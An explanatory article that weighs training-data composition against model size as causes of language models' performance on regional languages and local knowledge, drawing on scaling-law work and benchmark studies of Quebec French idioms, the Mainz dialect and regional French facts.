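# Does training data or model size matter more for how well language models handle regional languages and local knowledge?

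## What is being compared, and why size and data are hard to separate

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write English well but usually do worse in languages with little text online, in dialects, and on questions about places that few people write about. Some researchers think this gap comes mainly from the text a model learned from. Others point to the model's size, since larger models tend to score higher on almost any test. The answer matters to a university that wants a good Basque model, for example, because it has to decide whether to collect Basque text or wait for the next, larger general model.

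### Parameters, tokens and shares

A language model is in effect a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Model size is the number of parameters, so an 8B model has 8 billion. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a large body of text (the corpus), and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant that follows instructions. Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on new text, often in one language. A regionally trained model has been trained from scratch, or trained further, mainly on text from one language or region.

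Data composition means which languages, regions and kinds of text make up the corpus, and in what shares. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens that is 0.1% Estonian contains 10 billion tokens of Estonian, whether the model trained on it has 1 billion parameters or 1 trillion.

Real corpora are more lopsided than this. The cleaned version of MADLAD-400, a public web corpus, has 2.8 trillion tokens in 419 languages (Kudugunta, *Fixing the Foundation*, 2026). An even split would give each language about 6.7 billion tokens, but the median language has 1.2 million, roughly ten novels' worth. The amount of text also varies widely among big languages. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports in *ÜberWeb* (2026) that FineWeb2, another public corpus, has about 1,005 billion tokens of Russian and 25 billion of Hindi.

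Text in a regional language and text about the region are also different kinds of data. An English encyclopedia article about Tallinn contains facts about Estonia but no Estonian text, and a phone manual written in Estonian contains no such facts.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that the composition of the training data matters more than model size. If so, a small model trained on plenty of local text should beat a much larger one trained without it, and adding parameters while keeping the same corpus should do little to change scores on regional languages and local knowledge.

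The weak form is that size helps, possibly a lot, but only where the corpus contains the language or the facts. This is hard to deny when the text is missing entirely, since no model can recall the winner of a village election that no document in its corpus mentions. The disagreement is over text that is present but scarce. If a large model can learn a fact from three mentions and a small one needs three hundred, then size partly substitutes for data, which counts against the strong form but not the weak one.

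The early scaling laws help to put this precisely. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that a model's average prediction error, its loss, falls in a regular way as parameters (N) and training tokens (D) grow. In Hoffmann's version:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model could remove, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. The other two terms are roughly the penalties for too few parameters and too little text. If the size penalty for some language were 0.1 and the data penalty 1.0 (invented numbers), even an infinitely large model would lower the loss by only 0.1. If the numbers were swapped, more text would hardly help. So whether size or data matters more depends on which shortage a given model has in a given language.

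These laws treat all the tokens in D as equivalent, and Kudugunta notes that most scaling research still assumes a fixed mix of data. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* that a trillion tokens would be useless if every one of them were the word "the". Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments and split D into text in the target language, text in a few languages that may help it, and everything else. When they counted only the target language's tokens, their law fitted the multilingual results moderately well (an R² of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit). Including the tokens in other languages raised the R² to 0.98. Text in other languages therefore adds something to the 10 billion tokens of Estonian. Repeating the same text helps less each time. With U tokens of distinct text, the law caps the effective amount at U(1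 + 1/λ), where λ is another fitted constant, however many times the model trains on it.

All of this concerns loss, which is an average over a lot of text, so a model can have a low loss without having learned anything about a particular town.

### Composition, amount and quality

Many papers use the word "data" for three different things: the total amount of text, the amount in a particular language, and that language's share of the total. If a developer doubles the 10-trillion-token corpus and keeps every share the same, the amount of Estonian doubles with no change in composition. If the developer instead raises the Estonian share to 0.2% and keeps the total at 10 trillion tokens, the amount of Estonian also doubles, but the developer has to remove other text.

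In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a language's share of the training data separately from the amount of text in that language. They trained 1.1B-parameter models on 30 languages and varied the share of English. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, loss in the other languages stayed fairly stable until English made up about 40% of the corpus, and then got worse. In a second series, they kept 90 billion non-English tokens and added English on top, up to 225 billion tokens in all. The other languages then barely suffered, even when English made up 60%. They had done worse in the first series because they lost some of their own text, and the percentage of English seems to have mattered little. Claims about data composition that rest only on shares can miss this effect.

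Data quality is another variable. DatologyAI trained 3B models on 60 billion tokens each, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. With model size, token count and language split held constant, cleaning up the English half alone improved scores in the other language by 3.9% on average, in relative terms, and curating both halves brought gains of up to 16.9%. This is a large effect that can't be seen from parameter count or language share. However, the company has a commercial interest in the result, and its curation includes selecting documents and synthetically rephrasing text, which probably changes the mix of topics as well as the quality.

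Liu and colleagues found weaker evidence for the same conclusion in a wider set of models. They tried to predict the scores of 92 open models on 12 benchmarks. Predictions based only on size and token count were 3 to 28% worse, in relative terms, than predictions that also used data composition and design details. But this is a correlation across finished models, the extra information includes architecture as well as data, and the benchmarks are mostly in English.

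### The curse of multilinguality

A well-known argument holds that size should matter more for a model that serves many languages. Languages share much of a model's capacity, but each also needs some of its own, so adding languages to a model of fixed size eventually makes it worse at each of them. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Chang and colleagues, in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), found it across more than 8,400 models and attributed it to limited capacity, though their largest model had only 45 million parameters. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) makes the natural inference that small models suffer most.

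The curse of multilinguality looks mild in larger models. Foroutan and colleagues went from 25 to 400 languages with 3B-parameter models, holding English at 40 billion tokens. English loss stayed at 2.678 when the other languages kept their natural proportions. It rose slightly, to 2.707, when they gave rare languages extra weight, which they attribute to the noisier text this brought in. Longpre and colleagues find that limited capacity does hurt performance, but only a little. They estimate that a developer can support four times as many languages, with no loss to the existing ones, by using 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens. That is 32% less text per language, which is enough because training on one language improves performance on others.

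DatologyAI goes further and attributes much of the curse to faults in the data that developers can correct. Other work from 2026 makes that hard to accept as a general rule. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), on converting informal spelling to standard spelling, reports that performance fell by about 40% at 12 languages when the data grew with each language, and by about 52% when the total stayed fixed, so adding data did not prevent most of the loss. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), on models that read text as images, performance fell as languages were added even though each kept the same amount of data, and a larger model more than recovered the loss. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) offers a proof that the space in which a model represents meaning needs to grow only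 with the logarithm of the number of languages. Capacity therefore does limit performance, especially in small models, though probably less than researchers thought in 2023.

### Comparing models that already exist

Few groups can afford to train models just to answer this question, so most of the evidence comes from testing models that others have released. Two comparisons provide most of that evidence.

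One comparison is between models of different sizes in the same family, meaning the same maker and generation. Such models, for example an 8B and a 70B, have usually been trained on similar text, so a difference in their scores is mostly an effect of size. The match is only rough, because makers sometimes train the small model partly on the large one's output. A larger model also takes more computation per token, so the compute spent on each language rises with size. The comparison can show what more parameters do with that corpus, but not what they would do with a better one.

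The other comparison is between models of equal size from different families. Their corpora differ, but so do their length of training and post-training, and any of these could cause a gap in performance. If the sizes differ too, the cause is even harder to isolate. DatologyAI's 3B model, after training on 1 trillion tokens, outperforms Liquid AI's 1.2B model, which was trained on 28 trillion. The result is suggestive because the smaller model had far more text, but the larger model also had better data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of data quality.

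Continued pretraining allows a cleaner comparison because the same model can be tested before and after it is trained on local text. Many regional models are also built this way because it is more economical. Longpre and colleagues found that, for 2B models, starting from an existing multilingual model beats starting from scratch until training passes 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. FineWeb2 has 25 billion tokens of Hindi, well below that range.

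### Why proprietary models cannot settle it

Both comparisons require information about the models' size and training data. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so at least its size is public. Proprietary models are available only through their makers' services, and often neither their size nor the make-up of their training data is known.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on what they disclose. Eight earned no points for the properties of their training data, which include its size and language composition. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford CRFM, the research center behind the index, names six companies, including Google and OpenAI, that earned nothing for basic information about the model, such as its size. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which release models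 with open weights, disclosed how much data they used but earned no points for disclosing its languages. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes OpenAI's statement that it trained its o3 model on "diverse datasets", and gives it zero. Under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI (2026) has since published a summary of GPT-5.2's training content with a section on the overall size of the data, but the overall size doesn't show how much of the data is in a particular language, such as Hausa.

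Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) ran into this problem in *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*. They measured how much usable text they could get from two commercial models, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in Hausa, which has at least 80 million speakers across West Africa, and Fongbe, which has about 2 million in Benin. They sent each model 150 prompts per language, 600 calls in all, asking for text such as letters, folktales and dialogues. They counted the words in an answer as usable if the answer had at least 20 tokens and an automatic classifier identified it as being in the right language.

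| Usable words per call | Hausa | Fongbe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 154.6 | 57.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0 | 1.4 |

The gaps are about sixfold and 41-fold. Adjovi and colleagues think differences in training data are the most plausible explanation, but say this can't be tested because neither OpenAI nor Google discloses how much of each language its corpus contains.

The study's explanation may be right, but the gap between the two models is weak evidence for it. The classifier recognized Gemini's answers as Fongbe more often than GPT-4o Mini's (63% against 53%). Gemini's answers were very short, averaging 18 words, and it is not obvious why a lack of Fongbe text would make them short. Gemini 2.5 Flash also generates hidden reasoning before it answers, unless the user turns this off. Because the study capped output at 1,024 tokens, that reasoning may have left too few tokens for some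 answers.

The gap between the two languages within one model is more informative. GPT-4o Mini produced 2.7 times as many usable words in Hausa as in Fongbe, and size cannot explain the difference because the same model produced both. The amount of training text in each language probably explains much of it, although the classifier penalizes answers that mix languages, and GPT-4o Mini often included French or English sentences in its Fongbe answers. These numbers don't show whether a larger model would narrow the gap.

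Some researchers try to get around the secrecy by measuring error agreement, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. High agreement may be a sign of shared data.

### What the tests measure

A score also depends on the kind of test. Translated tests put English questions into other languages. DatologyAI used tests with the same or parallel questions across languages, covering school science, academic subjects and reading comprehension. These tests measure whether a model can work in Hindi, but a model can do well on them while knowing very little about India. Native tests use questions that people wrote in the local language from local sources, such as regional exams. The usual measure is in-language accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly in their original language. Model size could easily help with one kind of test and not the other.

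Multiple-choice scores should be compared with chance level, the score from random guessing, which is 25% with four options. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 40% then means that it knows about 20% of the answers, and 55% means 40%, so a 15-point gain in score reflects a doubling in what the model knows. Scores near chance level are too low to support a comparison. If an 8B model and a 70B model both score 26%, size may be irrelevant, or the test may be too hard for both. For this reason, DatologyAI scored its small training runs differently.

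The last difficulty is contamination, the presence of test questions or their sources in the training data. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Contamination is a particular problem for native tests, because a corpus rich in local text is also more likely to include the local websites and exam papers the questions came from. A regionally trained model may therefore score higher because it has learned about the region or because it has already seen the test.

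## Quebec French idioms: 111 models and a weak effect of size

Idioms are a demanding test of a regional language because someone who knows standard French can follow most Quebec French sentences but has to learn the local sayings one by one. Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025) tested 111 language models on Quebec idioms in *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*. They concluded that size matters little and that the best models lead mainly because of their training data. However, the published scores show a larger effect of size than the paper's discussion suggests.

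### Ten definitions, one of them right

The researchers collected 4,633 Quebec expressions, mostly from two printed dictionaries, and 171 single Quebec words from websites. For comparison, they added 4,938 expressions from France, mainly from a book of the French public's favorite sayings. Each item has ten possible definitions, one correct and nine written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, so random guessing would score about 10%. The researchers used a similarity measure to remove false definitions too close to the correct one, replaced them with new ones written by GPT-4.1, and checked the final set by hand.

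One item is "attache ta tuque avec de la broche", literally "fasten your toque with wire" (a toque is a knitted winter hat). According to Ville de Shawinigan's *Capsule no 77* (2025), a language note from a Quebec town, the phrase can mean tying the hat on tightly for winter, and figuratively means getting ready for an eventful time. The nearest saying in France is "attache ta ceinture", or "buckle your seatbelt".

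The prompt gives the model the expression and ten definitions numbered 0 to 9, and the model must reply with only the number of the correct one. Two of the wrong options might be "to dress too warmly" and "to repair something with whatever is at hand" (both invented here). A model that has learned the words but not the idiom could easily pick either. It may also misinterpret "broche", which in France usually means a brooch or a roasting spit.

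### Size across families and within them

Scores on the Quebec expressions range from 2.2% for Google's Gemma 2 9B to 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Beauchemin and colleagues call the correlation with size weak, citing seven 32B models that score between 3.95% and 53.87%. (Their results list nine models of about that size, with the same range.) A 3B Llama model, at 17.6%, beats several 8B models and both 32B versions of OLMo 2. Models marketed for their reasoning ability also score across the whole range, which makes sense because reasoning is little help to a model with an idiom that wasn't in its training data.

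This shows that size alone doesn't determine the score. It doesn't show that size has little effect, because the 32B models come from different families. Within one family the picture can look quite different. These are the scores for the base versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, before post-training:

| Qwen2.5 | Quebec expressions | France expressions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.4% | 11.3% |
| 1.5B | 13.7% | 20.9% |
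| 3B | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| 7B | 13.1% | 38.6% |
| 14B | 34.8% | 49.0% |
| 32B | 48.5% | 72.2% |

After correction for guessing, the 32B model scores about 43% on the Quebec expressions and the 3B model about 6%, which is not a weak effect of size. The OLMo 2 base models, trained mainly on English, stay at or slightly below chance from 1B to 32B on expressions from both Quebec and France. Taken at face value, the two families fit the weak claim well, since size helps a lot when the training corpus includes the language but not at all when it contains little of it.

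### The same model on two kinds of French

The comparison between Quebec and France is better evidence for the data explanation. Of the 111 models, 73 (65.77%) did significantly better on the expressions from France, 10 (9.01%) did significantly better on the Quebec ones, and 28 showed no clear difference. Nearly all of the ten scored below 20% on the Quebec test, so they did poorly on both. Each model took both tests in the same format, and its size didn't change, so size can't explain the gap.

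Item difficulty might explain some of the gap. A book of favorite sayings probably contains better-known expressions than a dictionary that aims to be complete, and the researchers have not yet tested people from either place. The gap also narrows among the highest-scoring models. Qwen2.5 32B scores 24 points higher on France than on Quebec, while Claude Opus 4.1 scores less than 4 points higher (99.0% against 95.4%), although scores near 100% leave little room for a gap.

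### Models tuned for French

None of the models trained specially for French reached the top group, which Beauchemin and colleagues define as above 80% on both Quebec tests. This suggests that training on more French in general is not enough. They attribute the result to where the extra French came from. The makers of Chocolatine and French-Alpaca tuned them on English text machine-translated into standard French, and Lucie's makers collected their data in France. CroissantLLM's corpus includes documents from Quebec, but far more from France.

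The explanation is plausible, but these scores support it less firmly than they seem to. CroissantLLM and the three versions of Lucie score between 9.7% and 13.6% on the expressions from France, so they are at or near chance level in the standard language as well. They can't show that knowledge of standard French fails to carry over, because on this test they show almost none. That leaves three models:

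- French-Alpaca 8B falls from 48% on France to 24% on Quebec.
- The first Chocolatine falls from 33% to 10%.
- Chocolatine 2 falls from 72% to 11%.

The last drop looks suspicious and may come from an error in that run. Other models that score about 70% on idioms from France score between 34% and 49% on Quebec idioms, and it's hard to see how a model could do so well on the first set and no better than guessing on the second.

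Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) provide better support in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*. They tested nine models with 0.5B to 14B parameters on the same Quebec expressions, but scored the answers differently. CroissantLLM, a French-English model with 1.35B parameters, came last with 27.5%. Qwen2.5 0.5B, which is about a third of the size and has no special focus on French, scored 30.2%. Training on a standard language therefore doesn't seem to carry over to the idioms of its dialect, though this evidence comes from a few fairly small models.

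### Proprietary and open models

The largest gap in the study is between proprietary and open-weight models. Proprietary models average 83% on the Quebec expressions and 91% on the words, while open-weight models average 35% and 40%, even with the weakest group left out. Beauchemin and colleagues say the proprietary models' larger size explains part of this gap, but they attribute it mainly to data because size predicted little among the other models. Companies such as OpenAI train on larger and more varied collections of text, which may well include Quebec's websites, novels and newspapers, though the researchers can't check this.

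The paper says that hardware limited the open-weight models to about 32B parameters. If that were so, no open-weight model in the study would be comparable in size to the largest proprietary ones, and the effect of size could not be separated from the effect of undisclosed training data. A weak correlation below 32B is also little evidence of what happens above 100B.

The paper's results include larger open-weight models, which the researchers ran through outside services. The twelve with more than 100B parameters average 76% on the Quebec expressions and range from 45% to 86%. The nine at about 32B average 30%. Seven of the 27 models in the top group have open weights, and all seven are larger than 100B. Most of the gap between proprietary and open-weight models therefore disappears when the open-weight models are large.

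Larger models also tend to be newer and to have more training text, so this does not prove that size is the cause. Two models from Cohere show how much other factors can matter. Command R+, from August 2024, has 104B parameters and scores 45%. Command A, from March 2025, has 111B and scores 83%. The 7% difference in size can hardly account for the 38-point gap, but better data or better post-training might.

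The paper's grouping of the models has some minor errors, which don't change the comparisons above. It puts 40 models below random guessing on at least one Quebec test, 27 in the top group and 45 in between, which adds up to 112 rather than 111. It counts eight French-tuned models but places only seven, four in the bottom group and three in the middle. Its conclusion puts the share of models that did worse than guessing at over 40%, but 40 out of 111 is 36%.

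### Scores below chance

A model guessing at random on 4,633 questions would rarely score below 9%, yet the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 32B scores 3.95% and Gemma 2 9B scores 2.2%. This is probably because they often failed to reply with a single number, and the scoring counted whatever they wrote as wrong. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest instead that training on standard French misleads such models, but the same two models do even worse on the expressions from France (1.7% and 0.4%), where standard French can hardly mislead them.

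Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B appears twice in the results, apparently by accident. It scores 9.4% on Quebec and 0.0% on France in one row, and 34.1% and 67.3% in the other. The two rows presumably come from different set-ups, and the 67-point difference on France is larger than almost any effect that size or data could have in this study.

Khan and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer and counting the most probable one as its choice, so the model never has to type an answer. Llama 3.1 8B scores 35.9% this way, while Beauchemin's team reports 9.8% for the base model. The two studies use slightly different measures, accuracy and macro-F1 (the average of the results for the ten answer positions), but the scores are roughly comparable because the correct answer appears in each position about equally often. An earlier paper by Khan,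 Saidani and colleagues, *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), reported a macro-F1 of 5.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.8% for Llama 3.2 1B. A model that names the same position every time would also get 1.8%.

With probability scoring, the effect of size becomes consistent but small. Qwen2.5 rises from 30.2% at 0.5B to 39.1% at 14B, and Llama from 31.9% at 1B to 35.9% at 8B. Much of the jump between Qwen2.5 7B and 14B in the first study may therefore reflect better instruction following rather than better knowledge of Quebec French. This is evidence against the strong size effect in the table, at least up to 14B.

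It is hard to believe that a 0.5B model knows 30% of the idioms, as its score would suggest. The real definitions come from dictionaries and websites, while GPT models wrote the false ones, so a model may be able to pick out the real one by its style. Beauchemin's team worried that this would help GPT models in particular. Any advantage for GPT models can't be very large, because several Claude models beat all of them, and GPT-4o mini itself gets only 73.9%.

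The researchers also raise the possibility of contamination, since some of the websites they drew on were probably in the models' training data. This objection is slightly odd for idioms, because a model that learned the toque saying from a page like Shawinigan's learned it from text, as the data explanation predicts. It is a stronger objection to the broader claim that a high score shows a grasp of Quebec French, since a model could pass by memorizing a list of definitions.

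Some models also had trouble choosing between answers in a newer test. In *QFrBLiMa*, Chaoui and Khoury (2026) showed models two sentences that differed in one regional term, such as "casse-tête" (Quebec) and "puzzle" (France), and asked which was more typical of Quebec. They showed each of the 1,205 pairs in both orders and gave credit only if the model was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 about 76% and GPT-5.4 about 67%. Three open-weight models of 8B to 12B scored between 6.6% and 11.8%, mostly because they picked the first sentence 82 to 92% of the time. Size and data may both contribute to these differences, but nobody knows how much Quebec text any of these models had in training.

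### Adding Quebec text

Khan and colleagues also tested the data explanation directly by continuing to pretrain models on 30 million tokens of Quebec text each. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

Training on formal text (literature, news and Wikipedia articles about Quebec) raised CroissantLLM's score from 27.5% to 35.7%. That put the 1.35B model level with the unadapted Llama 3.1 8B, which has six times as many parameters. The type of text mattered much more than the amount. With an even mix of formal and informal text, 30 million tokens gave 33.7% and 60 million gave 33.8%. Leaving out the literature, with the total amount of text held constant, cut the score to 28.3%, while leaving out Wikipedia, a source twice as large, made no difference. The literary works date from 1800 to 1960, and Khan and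 colleagues suspect that their older vocabulary includes more of the traditional expressions in the test. Text from forums and social media lowered the scores of eight of the nine models by 3 to 8 points.

With the same formal text, the other eight models changed by between −2.2 and +1.5 points, and the two that started highest got worse, so this result is not strong evidence that data matters more than size. The unadapted Qwen2.5 14B, at 39.1%, beats every adapted model. Khan and colleagues warn that LoRA makes only small changes and may understate what larger models could gain, and 30 million tokens is very little compared with the trillions in the original training. The experiment shows that well-chosen local text can make up for a sixfold difference in size in a weak model, but not whether more of it would help a strong one.

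Chaoui and Khoury also found some benefit from starting with standard French. They trained five small text classifiers on the same labeled sample of Quebec and France texts. The three first trained on French ranked the sentence pairs correctly 10 to 14 points more often than the two first trained on English. Training on standard French may make a dialect easier to learn, even if it can't supply the dialect's idioms. But the classifiers also differ in design, so the starting language may not be the only cause.

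### The dialect of Mainz

Quebec French has millions of speakers and plenty of text online, whereas the dialect of Mainz, a city in western Germany, is dying out and rarely written. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) took 2,351 words from a 1966 dictionary, such as "Schimmes" (hunger), and tested twelve open-weight models of 4B to 120B parameters on 1,851 of them. The models had to write a definition without options to choose from, and Llama 3.3 70B judged whether it matched the dictionary.

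On average, the models defined 4.24% of the words correctly. The best was Llama 3.3 70B, with 6.27%, but it was also the judge and so graded its own answers. The same models averaged 86.89% on English words, so they had no trouble with the task itself. Size made a modest difference. The four small models (4B to 8B) averaged 2.5% and the four large ones (70B to 120B) averaged 5.3%. A roughly tenfold increase in parameters therefore doubled the score, but the large models still failed to define about 95% of the words correctly.

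Extra training in standard German didn't help either. Leo-HessianAI 70B, a version of Llama 2 trained further on German text, scored 4.81%, less than Llama 3.3 at the same size. Llama 2 is older, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The study included no proprietary models and none above 120B, the range in which the Quebec scores were highest.

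## The regions of France and the varieties of Spanish: the same places are least known to every family

The Quebec and Mainz tests were about words, but handling a region well also means knowing facts about it, such as what its factories make or where a local legend takes place. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of knowledge for the 13 regions of European France, including Corsica. It covered 32 open-weight models with 1B to 30B parameters and three stronger models available through their makers' online services. Size clearly affected the results, while the effect of French training was less clear. The paper also argues that some regions score low because the training data covers them poorly, but this is harder to establish.

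### Writing and checking the questions

The researchers collected French documents from open-access institutional archives and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write multiple-choice questions from them. They avoided existing quizzes, which mostly cover well-known facts. Each question has one correct answer, three plausible wrong ones and "I don't know", which counts as wrong. Random guessing scores 20% across all five options, or 25% if "I don't know" is never chosen.

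Gemini wrote 4,354 candidate questions. Two volunteers checked a quarter of these, looking things up where necessary, and judged 89% of that sample correct. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, then screened the rest using the volunteers' verdicts and comments as a guide. It reworded faulty questions and rated how specific each question was to its region. A question could not get the top rating if replacing the region's name with another's would not change its answer. After the screening, 3,173 questions remained.

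The researchers gave all of these questions to the 32 open-weight models and graded a question as easy if at least 80% of the models got it right, medium if 40 to 80% did, and hard if fewer did. Volunteers rechecked the 190 questions that fewer than 10% of the models got right and threw out 41, usually because sources conflicted or several answers were defensible. The final test has 3,132 questions: 808 easy, 1,387 medium and 937 hard. One easy question is which Breton forest is associated with Merlin's tomb (Brocéliande). A medium one is which industry was unusually common among mid-sized companies around the town of Oyonnax in 2011 (plastics).

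None of the open-weight models scores above 41% on the hard questions, partly because a question counts as hard only if most of these same models failed it. This selection doesn't affect the scores on the whole test. Unless noted, the scores below are averages over three runs, with zero, one and three solved examples in the prompt.

### How much a larger model gains

Across the 32 models, the correlation between size and accuracy is 0.64, so size accounts for about 41% of the variation in scores. A tenfold increase in parameters goes with a gain of about 28 points. The models come from many makers, so the trend is worth checking within single families.

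The best model family for this is Luciole, from OpenLLM-France, a consortium that builds open French models. Its *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Base* and *Model Card for Luciole-1B-Base* both list about 5 trillion training tokens, of which 41.9% are English, 30.4% French, and 0.4% French creoles and regional languages such as Breton and Corsican. The 23B model's training data is also about 30% French, according to OpenLLM-France's website.

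The trend predicts a gain of 28 × log₁₀(size ratio). From Luciole-8B (8.1 billion parameters) to Luciole-23B (23.2 billion), the ratio is 2.9 and its logarithm is 0.46, so the predicted gain is 13 points. The actual gain is 5 points, from 70.8% to 75.6%. Other steps come closer to the trend:

| Step within a family | Size ratio | Predicted gain (points) | Actual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luciole 1B to 8B | 6.2 | 22 | 26 |
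| Luciole 8B to 23B | 2.9 | 13 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 23 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 4B to 9B | 2.1 | 9 | 7 |

Size therefore matters a lot for local knowledge even when the data stays about the same, at least up to about 8B. The gain from Luciole-8B to the largest Luciole model is small, which may mean that the largest model has little left to learn from this corpus, as the scaling laws would suggest. But this is only one family, and Luciole-8B has a different architecture from the 1B model. Luciole-1B also chose option B for 55% of the questions when given no solved examples, so its score probably understates its knowledge and exaggerates the gain from 1B to 8B.

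The models behind online services score much higher. Gemini 3.8 Flash averages 95.2%, GLM-5.3-Flash 86.5% and GLM-5.3 85.4%. An earlier Gemini wrote the questions, so their style and content may favor Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Almeida Carneiro and colleagues acknowledge. That can't explain why the two GLM models beat the best French-trained model by about 10 points, even though their Chinese developer has no special focus on France. The paper doesn't give the size of any of the three models, so their higher scores could come from more parameters, more text or better training.

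### What French training adds

Luciole-23B scores 75.6%, the highest of the 32 open-weight models in the study. Its lead may come from its size rather than its French training data, because it is the largest of these models that uses all its parameters for each token. GLM-4.7-Flash, which scores 69.8%, has 30B parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about 3B of them for each token. None of the other open-weight models has more than 12.2B. At a smaller size, the general-purpose Qwen3.5 9B scores 72.8%, slightly more than Luciole-8B.

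The models of 7B to 8B provide better evidence that something besides size matters. Without Claire-7B and Vigogne-7B, they range from 49.4% to 70.8% (Luciole-8B), and on the 28-point trend, closing that gap would take almost six times as many parameters. Those two models are excluded because they had trouble with the format. When given no solved examples, Claire-7B chose option D 56% of the time and Vigogne-7B 50%. (CroissantLLM, a smaller model that did badly on the Quebec idioms, is at chance level here too.) If Claire-7B and Vigogne-7B were included, the range would start at 21.4% (Claire-7B), and closing the gap would take nearly 60 times as many parameters.

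All three low-scoring models are among the twelve that the paper classes as French-specific, a label that covers very different kinds of training. In *Luth*, Lasbordes and Gad (2025) tuned small existing models on 338 million tokens of French instructions and answers, mostly built from translated English prompts. This should help a model respond well in French but is unlikely to teach it much about a town like Oyonnax.

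Claire-Mistral-7B, a version of Mistral 7B trained further on French dialogue, averages 55.5%, against 60.8% for the original. Most of the loss comes from the run without solved examples, where it chose option A more than half the time. With three examples, the two models are almost level, at 60.1% and 61.2%. The extra French seems to have added no regional knowledge, presumably because everyday conversation contains few facts of this kind.

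Lucie and Luciole are a more useful comparison because the same consortium built both. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus that combines web pages with French cultural heritage documents to offset the dominance of English in other datasets. Lucie-7B scores 55.5%, 15 points below Luciole-8B. On the trend, the difference in size accounts for only about 2 of those points, and French made up about 30% of the training data for both. According to slides from inno3 (2026), a French consulting firm, the total rose from 3 to 5 trillion tokens, so the amount of French rose from roughly 0.9 to 1.5 trillion.

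Luciole probably scores higher partly because it was trained on more text. OpenLLM-France also describes a second phase of pretraining with higher-quality data and a third with some instruction-style text, while Lucie's instruction tuning was light. So this pair supports the idea that data matters, but mainly through its amount and quality, since the share of French hardly changed. In the card for *Luciole 1B Instruct 1.1*, the consortium says it plans versions with a higher proportion of French, which may provide a more direct test.

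The OpenLLM France project supported work on both CARTE and Luciole, whose 23B model came first among the open-weight models. There is no sign that this shared support affected the questions. However, the paper reports no check on whether Luciole's training text, which is public, includes the documents the questions are based on.

### Regional words in France

The test's CARTE-LV subset has 220 questions on regional vocabulary and usage, and the French-specific models have no systematic advantage on it. When given no solved examples, they average 49% on both the subset and the full test, while the general multilingual models average 64% on the subset and 60% on the full test. These averages are a little unfair to the French group because it contains more models near chance level, but the best models show a similar pattern. Luciole-8B beats the similarly sized Gemma 4 E4B by 6 points on the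 full test, but both score 74.1% on the subset. Mistral Nemo, with 12B parameters, scores 78.6% on the subset, slightly above Luciole-23B's 77.3%.

Almeida Carneiro and colleagues suggest that regional varieties are as scarce in French-centered corpora as in multilingual ones. That would fit the Quebec results, where Beauchemin and colleagues found no benefit from tuning on the French of France. The suggestion remains a guess, because Almeida Carneiro and colleagues did not count regional words in any corpus. Their test also had only 220 questions, so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

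### A stable order of regions

The paper sorts the 32 models into three groups, which it calls families: French-specific, European multilingual and general multilingual. It finds that all three know the regions in much the same order, and infers that the order reflects how well pretraining data covers each region, not the behavior of a few models. These are group averages for some of the regions, without solved examples:

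| Region | Questions | French-specific | European | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Île-de-France (Paris) | 324 | 55.4% | 69.7% | 67.9% |
| Corsica | 107 | 51.6% | 68.7% | 64.0% |
| Grand Est | 246 | 51.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| Brittany | 200 | 50.7% | 63.0% | 60.5% |
| Hauts-de-France | 190 | 49.6% | 63.8% | 61.1% |
| Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur | 331 | 46.4% | 61.1% | 58.1% |
| Occitanie | 212 | 47.4% | 56.8% | 53.8% |
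| Centre-Val de Loire | 137 | 46.5% | 52.7% | 55.7% |

The same five regions lead in every group, with Île-de-France, Corsica and Grand Est always first, second and third. The order is less stable at the bottom. Centre-Val de Loire is in the last two in every group, but Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur is last in the French-specific group and in the middle of the other two. The order of the eight lowest regions in the French-specific group is almost meaningless, because they are within 1.3 points of each other.

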